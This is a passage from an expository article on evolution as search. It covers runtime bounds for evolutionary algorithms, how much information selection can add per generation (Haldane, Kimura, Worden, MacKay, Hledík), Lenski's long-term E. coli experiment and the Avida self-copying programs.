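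Paixão and colleagues proved that there is a sharp threshold near this value. If Nβ is at least ½ ln(11n), the expected number of mutations is of the order of (n log n)/β. If Nβ is smaller than ½ ln n by any constant factor, the time is almost certainly exponential in a power of n. In the journal version, Paixão, Pérez Heredia and colleagues (2016), in *Towards a Runtime Comparison of Natural and Artificial Evolution*, relaxed the first condition to 2(N − 1)β ≥ ln(cn) for any constant c above 1.2. They also gave a more exact bound:

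(1 + 1/(2β)) × (e·n·ln n + a term proportional to n)

The first factor accounts for improvements lost by chance. If each mutation changes exactly one bit, which suits this regime better, the e disappears.

For n = 100 and β = 0.01, the threshold is about 230 individuals. When each mutation changes one bit, the model can be solved exactly. Starting from all zeros, a population of 1,000 needs about 26,000 mutations to reach the best string, while a population of 100 needs about 140 million. Before then, the smaller population climbs to about 88 correct bits and stays near that level, because losses then spread as often as gains. The exponential time is the time to reach a perfect string, which an organism doesn't need to live well.

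### Accepting a loss

Being able to accept worse variants can also help. The Cliff function resembles Jump, which has a gap just before the best string, except that on Cliff the score starts to rise again straight after the drop. With a gap of width d, a string x with |x| ones scores:

- |x|, if |x| ≤ n − d
- |x| − d + ½, otherwise

With n = 10 and d = 3, the score rises to 7 for seven ones, falls to 5.5 for eight, and then rises to 6.5 for nine and 7.5 for ten. Once the (1+1) EA has reached seven ones, it rejects strings with eight or nine, so it needs on the order of n^d evaluations, as it does on the Jump function. A population in the SSWM model can accept the drop to 5.5 and then climb to 7.5.

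Paixão and colleagues proved that this makes the model faster than the (1+1) EA by a factor that is exponential in d, if d grows faster than log n. In the route they analysed, one mutation flips about 37% of the wrong bits, the population accepts the remaining drop in fitness, and selection corrects the other bits later. The gain is small relative to the total time, which stays close to n^d. Each bit that the mutation flips multiplies the waiting time by about n, while each bit left for later deepens the drop and divides the odds that the mutant spreads by about 1.2n. Ignoring constants, the journal version's proof gives a speed-up of (5/4)^d/(√n·log n), or roughly 300 for n = 1,000 and d = 50. Neither process would ever finish at that size, because the (1+1) EA needs of the order of 10^150 evaluations.

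The proof also sets β = 1 and N = ½ ln(9n), which gives a population of between four and five individuals for n = 1,000 and about eight for n = 1,000,000. The population has to be just large enough to climb, because a larger one would almost never accept a drop in fitness. The result is therefore a weak reason to expect large natural populations to cross wide valleys this way. According to *Evolution in the weak-mutation limit*, evolution in this regime on a complex landscape will probably end at a local peak rather than the highest one.

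### Favouring large gains

The (1+1) EA accepts every improvement, whatever its size, as does the Metropolis algorithm, an older search method that also accepts some losses. In the SSWM model, a large gain is much more likely to spread than a small one. Paixão and colleagues show why this difference can matter using Balance, a function other researchers had designed for a different purpose.

Balance splits the string into two halves. In the first half, only the unbroken run of 1s at the start counts, and each 1 in it is worth n points. In the second half, each 1 is worth one point. The best strings are those whose first half is all 1s. But if the second half has too many 1s (7n/16 or more) or too few (n/16 or fewer), the search falls into a trap that is very hard to leave.

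When n = 160, the second half starts with about 40 ones out of 80, and the trap begins at 70. Small gains are easy to find there at first because flipping any of the 40 zeros produces one, whereas only one particular bit extends the run in the first half. The (1+1) EA accepts every small gain, so it has a substantial chance of filling up the second half and falling into the trap first. It then needs at least n^√n further steps on average, or about 10^28.

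For the SSWM model, Paixão and colleagues chose β = n^(−3/2) and N = (ln n)/β, which gives a population of about 10,000 in this example. A gain of one point then spreads about once in 1,000 attempts, but a gain of 160 points spreads about once in seven. As a result, the first half keeps most of its speed while the second half becomes very slow. For large n, the second half gains at most about 0.13n ones before the first half is complete, which is too few to reach the trap 0.19n away. The model therefore reaches a best string in about n^(5/2) steps with probability very close to 1.

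Under weak selection, small gains have little effect on the model, which slows it on OneMax but keeps it out of the trap on Balance. This helps because the steep direction on Balance happens to be the right one. If the largest immediate gains led into the trap, a bias toward them would do harm.

### Where the time goes

The model can also show how much each cause slows natural evolution. Suppose a population of 1,000 starts with 100 sites wrong and has to correct them all, each correct site gives an advantage of about 1%, and each mutation changes one site. A search that kept every improvement would need 100 × H(100), or about 519 mutations, by the same sum as for the (1+1) EA on OneMax but without the factor e. In the model, only about one improvement in 50 spreads, which raises the total to about 26,200.

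Waiting for mutations takes far longer. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, puts the error rate of DNA copying at about 10^−8 per site per generation. With 1,000 individuals and 100 sites, a relevant mutation then arises once every 1,000 generations, and the climb takes about 26 million generations. That is 26 billion births, of which one in a million carries a relevant mutation.

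For comparison, assume that a computer scores a million candidates per second:

| Process | Evaluations or births | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Computer that keeps every improvement | 519 | 0.0005 seconds |
| Computer that uses Kimura's formula | 26,200 | 0.026 seconds |
| Computer that also scores every unchanged newborn | 26 billion | 7 hours |
| Population with 20-minute generations | 26 billion | 1,000 years |
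| Population with 20-year generations | 26 billion | 520 million years |

Chance losses account for a factor of 50, and the low mutation rate accounts for a factor of a million. The rate of reproduction accounts for the rest, a factor of about 1.2 million for 20-minute generations and 630 billion for 20-year ones. If nature produced as many candidates per second as the computer, the first two factors would still make the computer about 50 million times as fast.

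The calculation leaves out the time a successful mutation takes to spread, which Yudkowsky gives as 2 ln(N)/s generations, or about 1,400 here. For 100 mutations, that adds up to 140,000 generations, about half a percent of the total.

The population size matters more. A population of 100,000 produces mutations 100 times as often, and the formula would then give about 260,000 generations for the climb. But at the start a successful mutation would arise about every 500 generations and take some 2,300 to spread, so several would be spreading at once and the model would no longer apply. In a species without sex, the carriers of different improvements compete, and all but one line may die out. *Experimental Evolution as a High-Throughput Screen for Genetic Adaptations* illustrates this with a simulated population in which four improved lineages grow at the same time and only the fittest survives.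 In a sexual species, recombination can combine the improvements in one genome.

### Many sites in parallel

Real populations can improve many sites in parallel, so the time can grow much more slowly than the number of sites, n. In the worked example, each site needs its own successful mutation, but these mutations can occur and spread during the same period. Increasing the number of sites from 100 to 10,000 raises the time from 26 million generations to only about 49 million, as long as recombination keeps overlapping improvements from interfering with each other. The number of mutations needed grows as n log n, but a longer genome also produces proportionally more mutations per generation, so the number of generations grows only as log n.

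Wilf and Ewens (2010), in *There's plenty of time for evolution*, used this idea to answer the objection that evolution has not had enough time to produce complex species. The objection treats evolution as guessing a word of L letters from an alphabet of K. If every letter has to be right in the same round, the guesser needs K^L rounds on average. Wilf and Ewens instead let the guesser keep each correct letter and guess only the others again, much as a population keeps a better gene for the eye while it improves the liver. The mean number of rounds is then approximately

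(ln L + 0.577)/ln(K/(K − 1)) + ½

which for large K is close to K·ln L.

Their letters stand for genes. They assume a population with a million births a year, each with about five new mutations in genes or the regions that control them. Spread over 20,000 genes, that gives 250 mutations per gene per year. If one in 10,000 is an improvement, each gene has about a 1 in 40 chance of improving in a given year, so K = 40 and L = 20,000. The number of possible words is about 10^32,000, but Wilf and Ewens arrive at only about 390 rounds. (That figure uses just the ln L term, and the fuller formula gives 414.)

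A round in this example is a year, so a species would replace all its genes in about four centuries, which is unrealistically fast. Wilf and Ewens note that many favourable mutations die out by chance. If only 2% of them spread, as for a 1% advantage, K rises to about 2,000 and the number of rounds to about 21,000. Their model also leaves out the time a mutation takes to spread, which by Yudkowsky's formula is 2,763 generations for a 1% advantage in a population of a million. These corrections are large, but they are tiny compared with the difference between 414 and 10^32,000. The argument still refutes the claim that evolution must get everything right at once.

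In Wilf and Ewens's model, as in Dawkins's weasel program, improvements are independent: a correct letter counts whatever the others are. But one improvement can also depend on another. Yudkowsky considers a gene B that gives a 5% advantage, but only to carriers of another gene, A. While 1% of the population carries A, the average advantage of B is 0.05%, so a new copy of B has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of spreading. B is unlikely to spread until A is common, and a third gene that depends on B is unlikely to spread until B is common. If the 100 sites in the worked example could improve only in a fixed order, improving them all would take about 505 million generations instead of 26 million. With 20-year generations, that is about 10 billion years, more than twice the age of the Earth.

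### Searching without a slope

Even when steps must be taken in a fixed order, one useful step is always available. *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation* (Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues, 2014) studies the case where none is, by asking how long a population takes to find a new biological function rather than improve an existing one. A sequence that performs the function too weakly for selection to act on it is no fitter than one that doesn't perform it at all. The paper therefore treats the fitness landscape as flat except for a target region, which contains every sequence that differs from an ideal sequence in at most a given fraction of its letters.

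Where neighbouring sequences are equally fit, the population wanders at random. DNA has four letters, so a random sequence matches the ideal one in about a quarter of its positions. If half the letters are right, a random change is equally likely to hit a correct letter or a wrong one. It always spoils a correct letter but has only a one in three chance of fixing a wrong one, so the population is three times as likely to move away from the ideal sequence as towards it. Chatterjee and colleagues proved that the expected search time is exponential in the length of the sequence if the target allows fewer than three-quarters of the letters to be wrong. This holds even if the search starts just outside the target, because most searches drift away and take extremely long to return, which raises the average.

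If only half of a gene's 1,000 letters have to be right, the random walk takes more than 10^64 steps on average. Bacteria have had fewer than 10^14 generations in 3.5 billion years, even at one every 20 minutes. Even if 10^30 separate populations each took 10^14 steps from distant starting points, the chance that any of them succeeded would still be negligible.

Chatterjee and colleagues also argue that recombination can speed up the search at most in proportion to the length of the sequence. That limit can't apply to every landscape, since crossover saves much more on Jump. There, unlike on a flat landscape, selection has already filled the population with strings that are nearly right.

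The two papers reach such different answers because Wilf and Ewens assume that every correct step helps at once, while Chatterjee and colleagues assume that no step helps until the target is reached. Their flat landscape is meant to make the search easier than a rugged one would, since it has no local peaks where a population might get stuck. But it also has no slope leading from a distant sequence up to the target, and the bacterial gene that Papkou and colleagues measured had many rising paths to its highest peaks. Chatterjee and colleagues mention another possible exception, which is that some functions may be so common among short sequences that a large random sample will contain one. In 1993, researchers did isolate new RNA enzymes from a large pool of random sequences.

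Chatterjee and colleagues propose a solution for long sequences that they call a regeneration process. It assumes that gene duplication keeps producing spare copies of an existing gene that are only k changes away from a new function. A copy of length L mutates directly into one particular target sequence with probability k!/(3L)^k, since each mutation must hit one of the remaining wrong positions and pick the right letter out of three. For L = 1,000 and k = 3, that is about 1 in 4.5 billion. Nearly all the copies drift away from the target, but new ones keep starting from the same place, and doubling L only multiplies the number of attempts needed by eight. The process works even without selection along the way. Chatterjee and colleagues suggest testing it in the laboratory by putting k mutations into a working gene, enough to destroy its function, and counting the attempts needed to restore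 it.

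## How much information selection can add in a generation

The number of steps a population needs depends so heavily on the landscape that Wilf and Ewens arrived at a few hundred rounds and Chatterjee and colleagues at more than 10^64 steps. Some researchers have asked how much information selection can add to a genome in one generation, which doesn't require choosing a target. Their answers range from a fraction of a bit to thousands of bits.

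A site in DNA can hold any of four nucleotides. If selection ensures that it holds a particular one, it halves the possibilities twice, which adds two bits of information. Fixing n sites therefore adds 2n bits. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, explain this by imagining the same population evolving again under identical conditions. The sites under strong selection would turn out the same, while the others would probably differ and so contain no information. The human genome has about 3 billion sites, so it could hold at most 6 billion bits, and it probably holds far fewer.

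Selection can also control a site partially. Let φ(u) be the probability that a site holds variant u without selection, and ψ(u) the probability with selection. The information is then

D = Σ_u ψ(u) × log₂(ψ(u)/φ(u))

Suppose a site has two variants that are equally likely without selection. If selection makes the better one certain, D is 1 bit. If selection raises its probability only to 90%, D is about 0.53 bits, and at 67% it is about 0.09 bits.

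### Paying for information in deaths

In 1957 the British geneticist J. B. S. Haldane calculated how many deaths it takes for a species to replace one gene variant with a better one. Suppose that one organism in a million carries the better variant, and that the others are less likely to survive by a small fraction s. When the variant's share of the population is p, selection kills a fraction s(1 − p) of all organisms in each generation, and the variant's share grows by about the same fraction. The fractions killed therefore add up to about the natural logarithm of the variant's total growth. To take over the population, the variant's share must grow about a millionfold, and ln(1,000,000) is 13.8, so selection kills about 13.8 times as many organisms as live in one generation.

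The answer doesn't depend on the strength of selection, s, because stronger selection kills more organisms per generation but for fewer generations. Haldane often used a figure of about 30, since most of the species he had in mind carry two copies of each gene and one copy can hide the effect of the other. At that figure, if selection can remove about 10% of each generation, a substitution takes 300 generations. P. J. Darlington later compared six hypothetical cases and concluded that Haldane had overestimated the cost of selection, which is lower if, for example, selection is strong and the substitutions are few and large. But he still thought the cost was high enough that species in complex environments never finish adapting.

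Kimura (1961), in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*, calculated how many bits of information selection adds for a given number of deaths. He defined the information in a genotype by how improbable it would be by chance. A variant with a frequency of one in a million has that probability of being drawn at random, so fixing it adds log₂(1,000,000), or 19.9 bits. This is more than the two bits a nucleotide can hold because the measure includes how rare the variant was. Fixing the variant takes deaths equal to 13.8 times the population size, so selection adds 19.9/13.8 = 1.44 bits, or 1/ln 2, for each population's worth of deaths.

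Kimura took the loss of fitness due to substitutions to be 0.199 per generation, which gives 0.199/ln 2, or about 0.29 bits per generation. He estimated a total of about 10^8 bits since the Cambrian began, which he put at 500 million years ago. At 0.29 bits per generation, that total implies about 350 million generations, or one every year and a half. At two bits each, 10^8 bits would specify 50 million nucleotides, less than 2% of the human genome. Kimura derived the figure of 0.199 from the theoretical principle that evolution keeps the total loss of fitness as low as possible, not from counting deaths in any species.

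### Worden's limit

Robert Worden derived a similar limit in 1995 from the number of children each pair has. In *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, Worden (2022) restates it: a species can gain at most about log₂(c/2) bits per generation in the long run, where c is the average number of children per pair. This is because only two of the c children can survive to breed if the population stays the same size. Selection can therefore halve the possibilities once with four children per pair, which gives one bit, and three times with 16, which gives three bits.

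Worden counts only information visible in the phenotype. If half a species has blue eyes and half brown, it gains one bit by becoming entirely blue-eyed. It also gains a bit if the spread of its body weights halves. A whole species can typically gain at most a few bits per generation across all its organs and behaviours, so any one of them gains a small fraction of a bit. Worden concludes that only a few percent of the human brain's design can differ from that of other primate brains, because the human brain has been growing rapidly for only about two million years.

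### MacKay's argument, step by step

The physicist David MacKay (2002) reached a very different answer in *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms*, using a model that is essentially OneMax with a sexual population. Each organism has G sites, each either good or bad, and its fitness is the number of good ones. The N organisms pair up at random, and each pair has four children, who inherit each site from either parent with equal probability. The fitter half of the children become the next parents. By Worden's formula, this species can gain at most one bit per generation.

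Suppose that G and N are both 1,000 and the genomes start out random:

1. A genome has 500 good sites on average, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × ½ × ½), or about 15.8.
2. The upper half of a bell curve lies on average 0.8 standard deviations above the mean. Selecting the fitter half therefore adds about 12.6 good sites, and the new parents average nearly 513.
3. Crossover gives each child about half of each parent's good sites, so the children also average nearly 513. It also reshuffles the sites, which restores much of the variation that selection removed.
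4. Selection then acts on the children. Their standard deviation settles at about 78% of the original one, so the gain settles at about 10 good sites per generation, and it shrinks as fewer bad sites remain.

Going from 500 good sites to 1,000 adds 1,000 bits of information, so each additional good site counts for about two bits. The population therefore gains about 20 bits per generation at first, even though selection only removes half the children. It can gain this much because each death removes many bad sites at once. In the first round, the children that die each have about 25 more bad sites than those that survive.

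Without crossover, new variation has to come from mutation, which is harmful on average once most sites are good. Suppose 750 of the 1,000 sites are good. A random mutation hits a good site three times out of four, so it lowers fitness by half a point on average. With k mutations per child, the mean falls by k/2, while selection on the resulting variation raises it by about √k. The net gain, √k − k/2, is largest at k = 1, where it equals half a good site, or about one bit. The gain falls to zero at k = 4, and with more mutations the population gets worse. This result doesn't depend on the length of the genome. A sexual population with 750 good sites gains about 8.5 good sites per generation, or 17 bits.

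MacKay's formulas give the following averages, assuming that the asexual population always has the best possible mutation rate:

| Generation | Good sites with crossover | Good sites with mutation alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 |
| 10 | 598 | 550 |
| 20 | 692 | 571 |
| 40 | 855 | 600 |
| 80 | 1,000 | 641 |

The asexual population needs between 1,000 and 2,000 generations to reach 1,000 good sites. MacKay's simulation of a sexual population of this size followed the theoretical curve closely.

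The gain grows with √G because the standard deviation does. The sexual population needs about 2.5√G generations to make every site good. For a genome of 100 million sites, that is about 25,000 generations, with an average gain of 4,000 bits per generation. If the population size N is much smaller than √G, some sites become bad in every member by chance, and crossover can't repair them. MacKay also points out that choosing survivors from among 2N children can't convey more than 2N bits.

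MacKay thought that a limit of one bit per generation was hard to reconcile with the differences between humans and other apes. He counted about 400,000 generations since their lines split, which would allow 400,000 bits, but estimated that human and chimpanzee DNA differ by about 700 million bits. He acknowledged that many of those differences may have no effect on fitness, but doubted that this could account for a factor of more than a thousand.

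### How much a genome can keep

In *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (2007), Yudkowsky argued that a one-bit limit would restrict how much information a genome can hold, because selection also has to remove harmful mutations. He claimed that a mammal species gains at most one bit per generation, and that every harmful mutation eventually causes one death, however slight the harm. From a rate of one copying error per 100 million nucleotides, he concluded that selection could maintain at most about 100 million meaningful nucleotides, or 25 megabytes.

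Yudkowsky then wrote a simulation to check the argument, but it didn't produce the expected result. In an addendum to the post, he reported that Wei Dai had rewritten the program and found that the amount of information a genome could keep scaled as the inverse square of the mutation rate. He withdrew his calculation but still thought that about one bit per generation fits the observed pace of evolution.

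One death can remove more than one mutation because the organisms that die carry more harmful mutations than average, as in MacKay's example. Yudkowsky and others explain in *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)* that it was a mistake to assume otherwise. In a sexual population with a genome of G sites, a round of selection can remove a number of mutations proportional to √G, while copying adds m × G new ones, where m is the error rate per site. The two balance when G is about 1/m². For an error rate of 10^−8, that is 10^16 sites, millions of times as many as the human genome has. So we can't tell from the mutation rate alone whether most human DNA is meaningless.

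Chris Watkins, in *Selective Breeding analysed as a Communication Channel*, derived the same inverse-square law by imagining a prisoner, Alice, who can send messages only by breeding flies. She chooses which flies reproduce in each generation, then releases them. Bob catches one fly outside and reads its genome. The longest message Alice can reliably send measures how much information selection can put into each fly. At a mutation rate of 0.001 per site, asexual flies that are nearly all perfect copies can carry up to about 690 bits. In the sexual model, the limit approaches about 115,000 bits as the genome gets longer.

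Most of those 115,000 bits are spread thinly across a very long genome. Each site is only slightly more likely to be good than bad, but the total is large because there are so many sites. An asexual population could match this only if its size were exponential in 1/m. Watkins's result is for a simplified form of sex in which each of a child's sites may come from a different parent. The capacity was somewhat lower in his simulations with two parents.

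### Does fitness add up?

In a 2022 reply to MacKay, Worden admits that his own proof was not rigorous, but he calls MacKay's assumption that fitness is a sum of independent contributions absurd. How a protein folds depends on its whole sequence, so correcting one nucleotide after another would not steadily improve a useless protein. A chain of chemical reactions in a cell stops if any one of its enzymes fails. Worden therefore argues that fitness is at least a product of many factors, which is zero if any factor is zero.

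The point about products is weaker than it looks, because a product of positive factors ranks organisms in the same order as the sum of the factors' logarithms, and MacKay's method of selection uses only the ranking. Multiplication causes problems when a factor is zero or close to it, or when changing one gene alters the effect of changing another. MacKay expected sex to keep its advantage despite such interactions, and simulated a fitness function in which pairs of sites interact. Worden accepts that the fast gains persisted in that simulation, but considers the function still essentially additive.

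Worden also gives an example of how slow evolution should be. A new sense organ requires 40 bits of design and raises fitness by 20%. The chance of getting all 40 bits at once is about 1 in 10^12, so the organ has to evolve in ten steps of four bits, each raising fitness by 2%. At the start of each step, one organism in 16 has the right four bits by chance, and it takes about 130 generations for them to spread to half the population. The ten steps take 1,300 generations, which is 0.03 bits per generation. Worden can't think of any way for sex to make the bits spread faster.

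However, the example follows only one organ. Sex doesn't make a single variant spread faster, but it lets many variants spread at the same time without interfering with each other. If 1,000 independent traits were each improving at Worden's pace, the species would gain 30 bits per generation. The differences in fitness would still be modest, with a variance of at most about 0.1, compared with 1 when half the children die and the rest reproduce equally. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how many improvements are available at once and how independent they are. Where each improvement must follow the previous one, Worden's slow pace is the better estimate.

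### A bound that includes chance

Hledík and colleagues proved a bound that doesn't depend on additive fitness:

information gained per generation ≤ k × N × C

Here N is the population size. The factor k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 for sexual reproduction in which selection acts on the choice of both parents. C is the cost of selection, averaged over the states that the population might be in, and it measures how much fitness varies within the population:

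C = Σ_g x_g × w_g × log₂ w_g

where x_g is the share of the population with genotype g, and w_g is that genotype's fitness divided by the population's average. If everyone is equally fit, every w is 1 and C is zero. If half the population is 10% fitter than average and half 10% less fit, C is about 0.0072 bits, and a sexual population of 1,000 can gain at most 14 bits per generation. If half the population has no offspring and the other half has twice the average, C is exactly 1 bit and the limit is 2,000 bits.

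More generally, if selection lets only the best two of every c children breed, C is log₂(c/2), which is Worden's limit. His limit omits the factor kN, which arises because each new generation involves kN separate choices of a parent. C measures how far selection shifts the odds of one such choice, so kN choices can shift the outcome by at most kN × C.

Whether a population gets anywhere near the bound depends on the strength of selection. Suppose that one of 100 asexual organisms carries a beneficial variant and no further mutations occur. Without selection, the variant would have a 1% chance of fixation. The information is the change in those odds, and the cost adds up over all generations until the variant is fixed or lost:

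| Advantage of the variant | Chance of fixation | Information gained (bits) | Total cost (bits) | Bits gained per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 2% | 0.0056 | 0.000057 | 98 |
| 3% | 6% | 0.08 | 0.001 | 77 |
| 10% | 18% | 0.5 | 0.012 | about 40 |
| Only carriers reproduce | 100% | 6.6 | 6.6 | 1 |

In the last row, selection forces all 100 choices of a parent to have the same result. Each choice has a cost of log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits, but the choices are redundant because together they establish only that the variant wins. Under weak selection, the variant's fate depends on many random choices over many generations. Selection shifts each choice slightly, and hardly any of the shifts are redundant, so the yield approaches N bits per unit of cost. Kimura's and Worden's limits were much stricter because their calculations left out this randomness. However, weak selection on a single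 variant achieves almost nothing, so a species needs many weakly selected sites to gain much information this way.

Hledík and colleagues simulated such a case, with 40 organisms, 1,000 freely recombining sites and an advantage of 1% for each good variant. Genomes started with about 500 good sites, and the number rose until mutation and selection balanced. At that point, selection amounting to only 0.0012 bits per generation maintained 88 bits of information. Each site held about 0.088 bits, so it had the good variant about 67% of the time. An average of about 670 good sites out of 1,000 is still some 11 standard deviations above what chance alone would give. They measured these 88 bits in the phenotype, the level that Worden considers relevant.

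The yield was about 71,000 bits per unit of cost, compared with about 1,400 if selection had been strong enough to remove every bad variant immediately. These figures describe how much information a population can keep, for which no general bound exists yet. When Hledík and colleagues repeated the experiment with 10,000 sites, genomes that didn't recombine kept less information at any given cost. Strong selection was also less efficient than the theory for independent sites predicts, because chance associations between sites interfered with it.

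For example, they calculate that a population of 10,000 with a cost of 0.03 bits per generation could accumulate 600 million bits, a tenth of the human genome's capacity, in a million generations. At Kimura's rate, it would take about two billion generations. They think this is unlikely to have happened, since some selection was probably strong and changing conditions would have reversed part of the progress. The result removes the mathematical case for a one-bit limit, but it doesn't establish how fast any real species has gained information.

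Physicists have derived other limits from the amount of variation in a population. *Limits on the Evolutionary Rates of Biological Traits* (García-Pintos, 2022, last revised 2024) gives limits on how fast selection, mutation and random drift can drive evolution. *A geometric speed limit for acceleration by natural selection in evolutionary processes* (Hoshino, Nagayama and colleagues, 2022) separates the contribution of selection from that of mutation. These limits apply to how fast measurable quantities such as traits can change, whereas the bound by Hledík and colleagues applies to information.

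### Paying for information in evaluations

A genetic algorithm can discard any number of candidates without going extinct. As Hledík and colleagues note, the relevant measure of effort is therefore the population size N rather than the number of deaths, because each candidate must be evaluated. Their bound on the information gained per generation is proportional to N, so a larger population can gain more, but each evaluation can still yield at most k × C.

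Stronger selection raises C but reduces the variation available to later generations. In MacKay's example with 1,000 sites, keeping only the best of the 2,000 children would add about 54 good sites in the first generation, compared with 12.6 for keeping the better half. But every string in the next generation would then be a copy of the same one, and crossover between copies produces nothing new. Hledík and colleagues point out that selection beyond some optimal strength may improve the immediate result but makes the long-term one worse. Watkins suggests that genetic algorithms might hold the most information if the strings are so long that mutation keeps the population from converging. That would suit a problem where many small contributions add up, but not one that needs every bit to be right.

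Crossover's large advantage per generation can also disappear when measured in evaluations. MacKay's sexual population takes about 80 generations of 2,000 children, or 160,000 evaluations, to make all 1,000 sites good. By the formula that Carvalho Pinto and Doerr quote for OneMax, the (1+1) EA needs about 17,000 evaluations for the same problem. The (1+1) EA has to perform its evaluations one after another, while the population can score all 2,000 children at once. With enough processors, the population would finish about 200 times sooner, even though it performs more than nine times as many evaluations.

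## Bacteria in flasks and self-copying programs

Richard Lenski, a microbiologist at Michigan State University, has studied evolution in flasks and on computers. His experiment with the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* began in February 1988 and is still running. In 2003, he and three colleagues published a study of computer programs that copy themselves with errors and compete for processor time. The populations in the last few calculations existed only on paper or in simplified simulations, but these two experiments have long records from which we can estimate how many candidates each one tried.

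### Twelve flasks

Lenski filled twelve flasks with nearly identical bacteria in a weak glucose solution. Each day, a researcher moves 1% of every population into fresh solution. The cells multiply a hundredfold within a few hours, run out of glucose and sit idle until the next transfer. Growing a hundredfold takes log₂(100) ≈ 6.6 doublings, so each population goes through about 6.6 generations a day. Every 500 generations, the laboratory freezes samples that it can later revive. In *The Forever Experiment*, by Darwin's Spectre, a colleague recalls pressing Lenski to use 30 to 50 populations, but the machine that swirled the flasks held only twelve.

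Jeffrey Barrick's laboratory in Texas took over the experiment in 2022. According to *LTEE Updates* (Barrick, 2025), the experiment reached 80,000 generations in August 2024 and restarted at Michigan State at 82,000 on 10 September 2025. The latest published count is 82,500, in November 2025. Moves and the pandemic interrupted the transfers, so the average since 1988 is just under six generations per calendar day. Contamination has also set some populations back, and one was 2,500 generations behind in 2024 (Barrick Lab, *80,000 Generations*).

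To measure progress, the researchers thaw the ancestor and grow it for a day in the same flask as an evolved strain. *Antibiotic susceptibility of Escherichia coli is affected by evolutionary history* (2026) uses the standard formula for relative fitness, which is the ratio of the two strains' doublings:

w = log₂(A₁/A₀) / log₂(B₁/B₀)

Here A₀ and A₁ are the numbers of evolved cells at the start and end of the day, and B₀ and B₁ are the numbers of ancestral cells. Suppose the strains start in equal numbers, the mixture grows a hundredfold in a day, and w is 1.5. The evolved strain then grows about 169-fold and the ancestor about 31-fold, so the evolved strain makes up 85% of the cells at the end of the day.

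Fitness rose quickly at first, then more slowly. According to Lenski in Focus' *Самый длительный эксперимент в своем роде*, it increased by about 30% in one population in the first 2,000 generations, apparently in three steps of about 10% each. NPR's *Bacterial competition in lab shows evolution never stops* (2013) gives the doubling time as about an hour for the ancestor and around 40 minutes for the 50,000th generation. Lenski's group predicted that it would fall to about 20 minutes after a million years. Olena reported in *Ever Evolving E. coli* that the group saw no upper limit to fitness. The slowdown doesn't show that the bacteria are close to a peak, because a curve can flatten and still rise forever, as a logarithm does.

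The shape of the curve may depend on how fitness is measured. Fink and Manhart (2026), in *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, show that common measures can lead to different results, so they reanalysed the first 50,000 generations both per day and per generation. The peaks of the fitness landscape may also move, because a genotype's height can change as the population does. *Frequency-dependent fitness effects are ubiquitous* (2025) reports that the effects of five mutations that often spread in the first few thousand generations depend on how common those mutations already are. Researchers had previously thought they were always beneficial.

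Six of the twelve populations had become hypermutators by generation 50,000, mostly because they had lost some of their ability to repair DNA. Lenski had started with two strains that differ by one DNA letter, which changes the colour of their colonies on a test plate but has no effect on fitness in the flasks. At generation 80,000, one of the hypermutator populations, from the white strain, produced a single red colony among a hundred or so white ones. At 80,500 about half were red, and at 80,767 all 54 were. Barrick found that the red cells had exactly reversed the original one-letter difference. Since the letter itself gives no advantage, it had probably spread by hitchhiking with a beneficial mutation, as wrong bits did in the Royal Road experiments.

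### Growing on citrate in air

The solution in the flasks also contains citrate, which *E. coli* can't normally absorb when oxygen is present. After about 33,000 generations, or 15 years, one population evolved the ability to grow on it. The bacteria already had a gene, *citT*, for a protein that brings citrate into the cell, but the gene was switched off in air. A copying error duplicated a stretch of 2,933 DNA letters containing *citT*. This put the second copy under the control of the neighbouring gene *rnk*'s promoter, which is active in air. A later change to a third gene, *dctA*, helped the cells recover succinate, a nutrient that had been leaking out.

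This account of the mechanism comes from *Answering Dave Farina on the Lenski Experiment* (2026), published by Science and Culture Today, a website that supports intelligent design. The article replies to Farina, a YouTuber who described much the same changes but claims that selection could not have favoured any of them individually. The article disputes this, citing work by Scott Minnich and colleagues that found an advantage at each stage: extra copies of *citT* let in a little citrate, the new promoter let in much more, and the change to *dctA* added a further gain. If Minnich and colleagues are right, selection could have favoured each change in turn, without the population first becoming less fit.

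*Origin of Biological Information?* (Science and Culture Today, 2026) objects that the bacteria only switched on a gene they already had. That is a fair description, and the citrate change is not evidence about how the transport protein first evolved. But new functions also arise from reused parts in the regeneration process that Chatterjee and colleagues proposed.

### How a program in Avida copies itself

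In an ordinary genetic algorithm, a central program scores the candidates and copies the good ones. In Avida, a system that Charles Ofria, Chris Adami and C. Titus Brown began to develop in 1993, each candidate is a program that has to copy itself. Its genome is a circular list of instructions, usually drawn from a set of 26, and it runs on its own simulated processor. As Ofria and Wilke, in *Avida*, explain, the processor has markers called heads that point to places in memory. A program reproduces roughly as follows:

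1. It places a read head at the start of its own genome and a write head in empty memory.
2. A copy instruction writes the instruction at the read head into the place marked by the write head, and both heads move forward.
3. A loop repeats step 2 until the whole genome has a copy.
4. A divide instruction splits off the copy. Avida puts the child in a nearby cell of a grid and deletes the program that was there.

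The copy instruction sometimes makes mistakes. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003), it replaced an instruction with a random one at a rate of 0.0025 per instruction copied. Each new genome also had a 5% chance of losing an instruction and a 5% chance of gaining one. A 50-instruction genome therefore averages 0.225 mutations per copy, and about one copy in five has at least one. Any sequence of instructions will run, so a mutation can make a program useless but can't cause a syntax error.

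Programs compete by copying themselves faster. Each receives processor time in proportion to its length, so a long genome isn't a handicap in itself. A program can multiply its share by reading in two strings of 32 bits and outputting the correct result of a logic function. The result has to be right in every bit, and each function earns its reward only once in a program's life. The nine functions are:

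| Functions | Processor time multiplied by |
|---|---|
| NOT, NAND | 2 |
| AND, OR_N | 4 |
| OR, AND_N | 8 |
| NOR, XOR | 16 |
| EQU | 32 |

The rewards multiply, so a program that computes all nine gets about 34 million (2^25) times as much processor time as an equally long one that computes none. Selection here is far stronger than for the 10% steps in the flasks.

### The evolution of EQU

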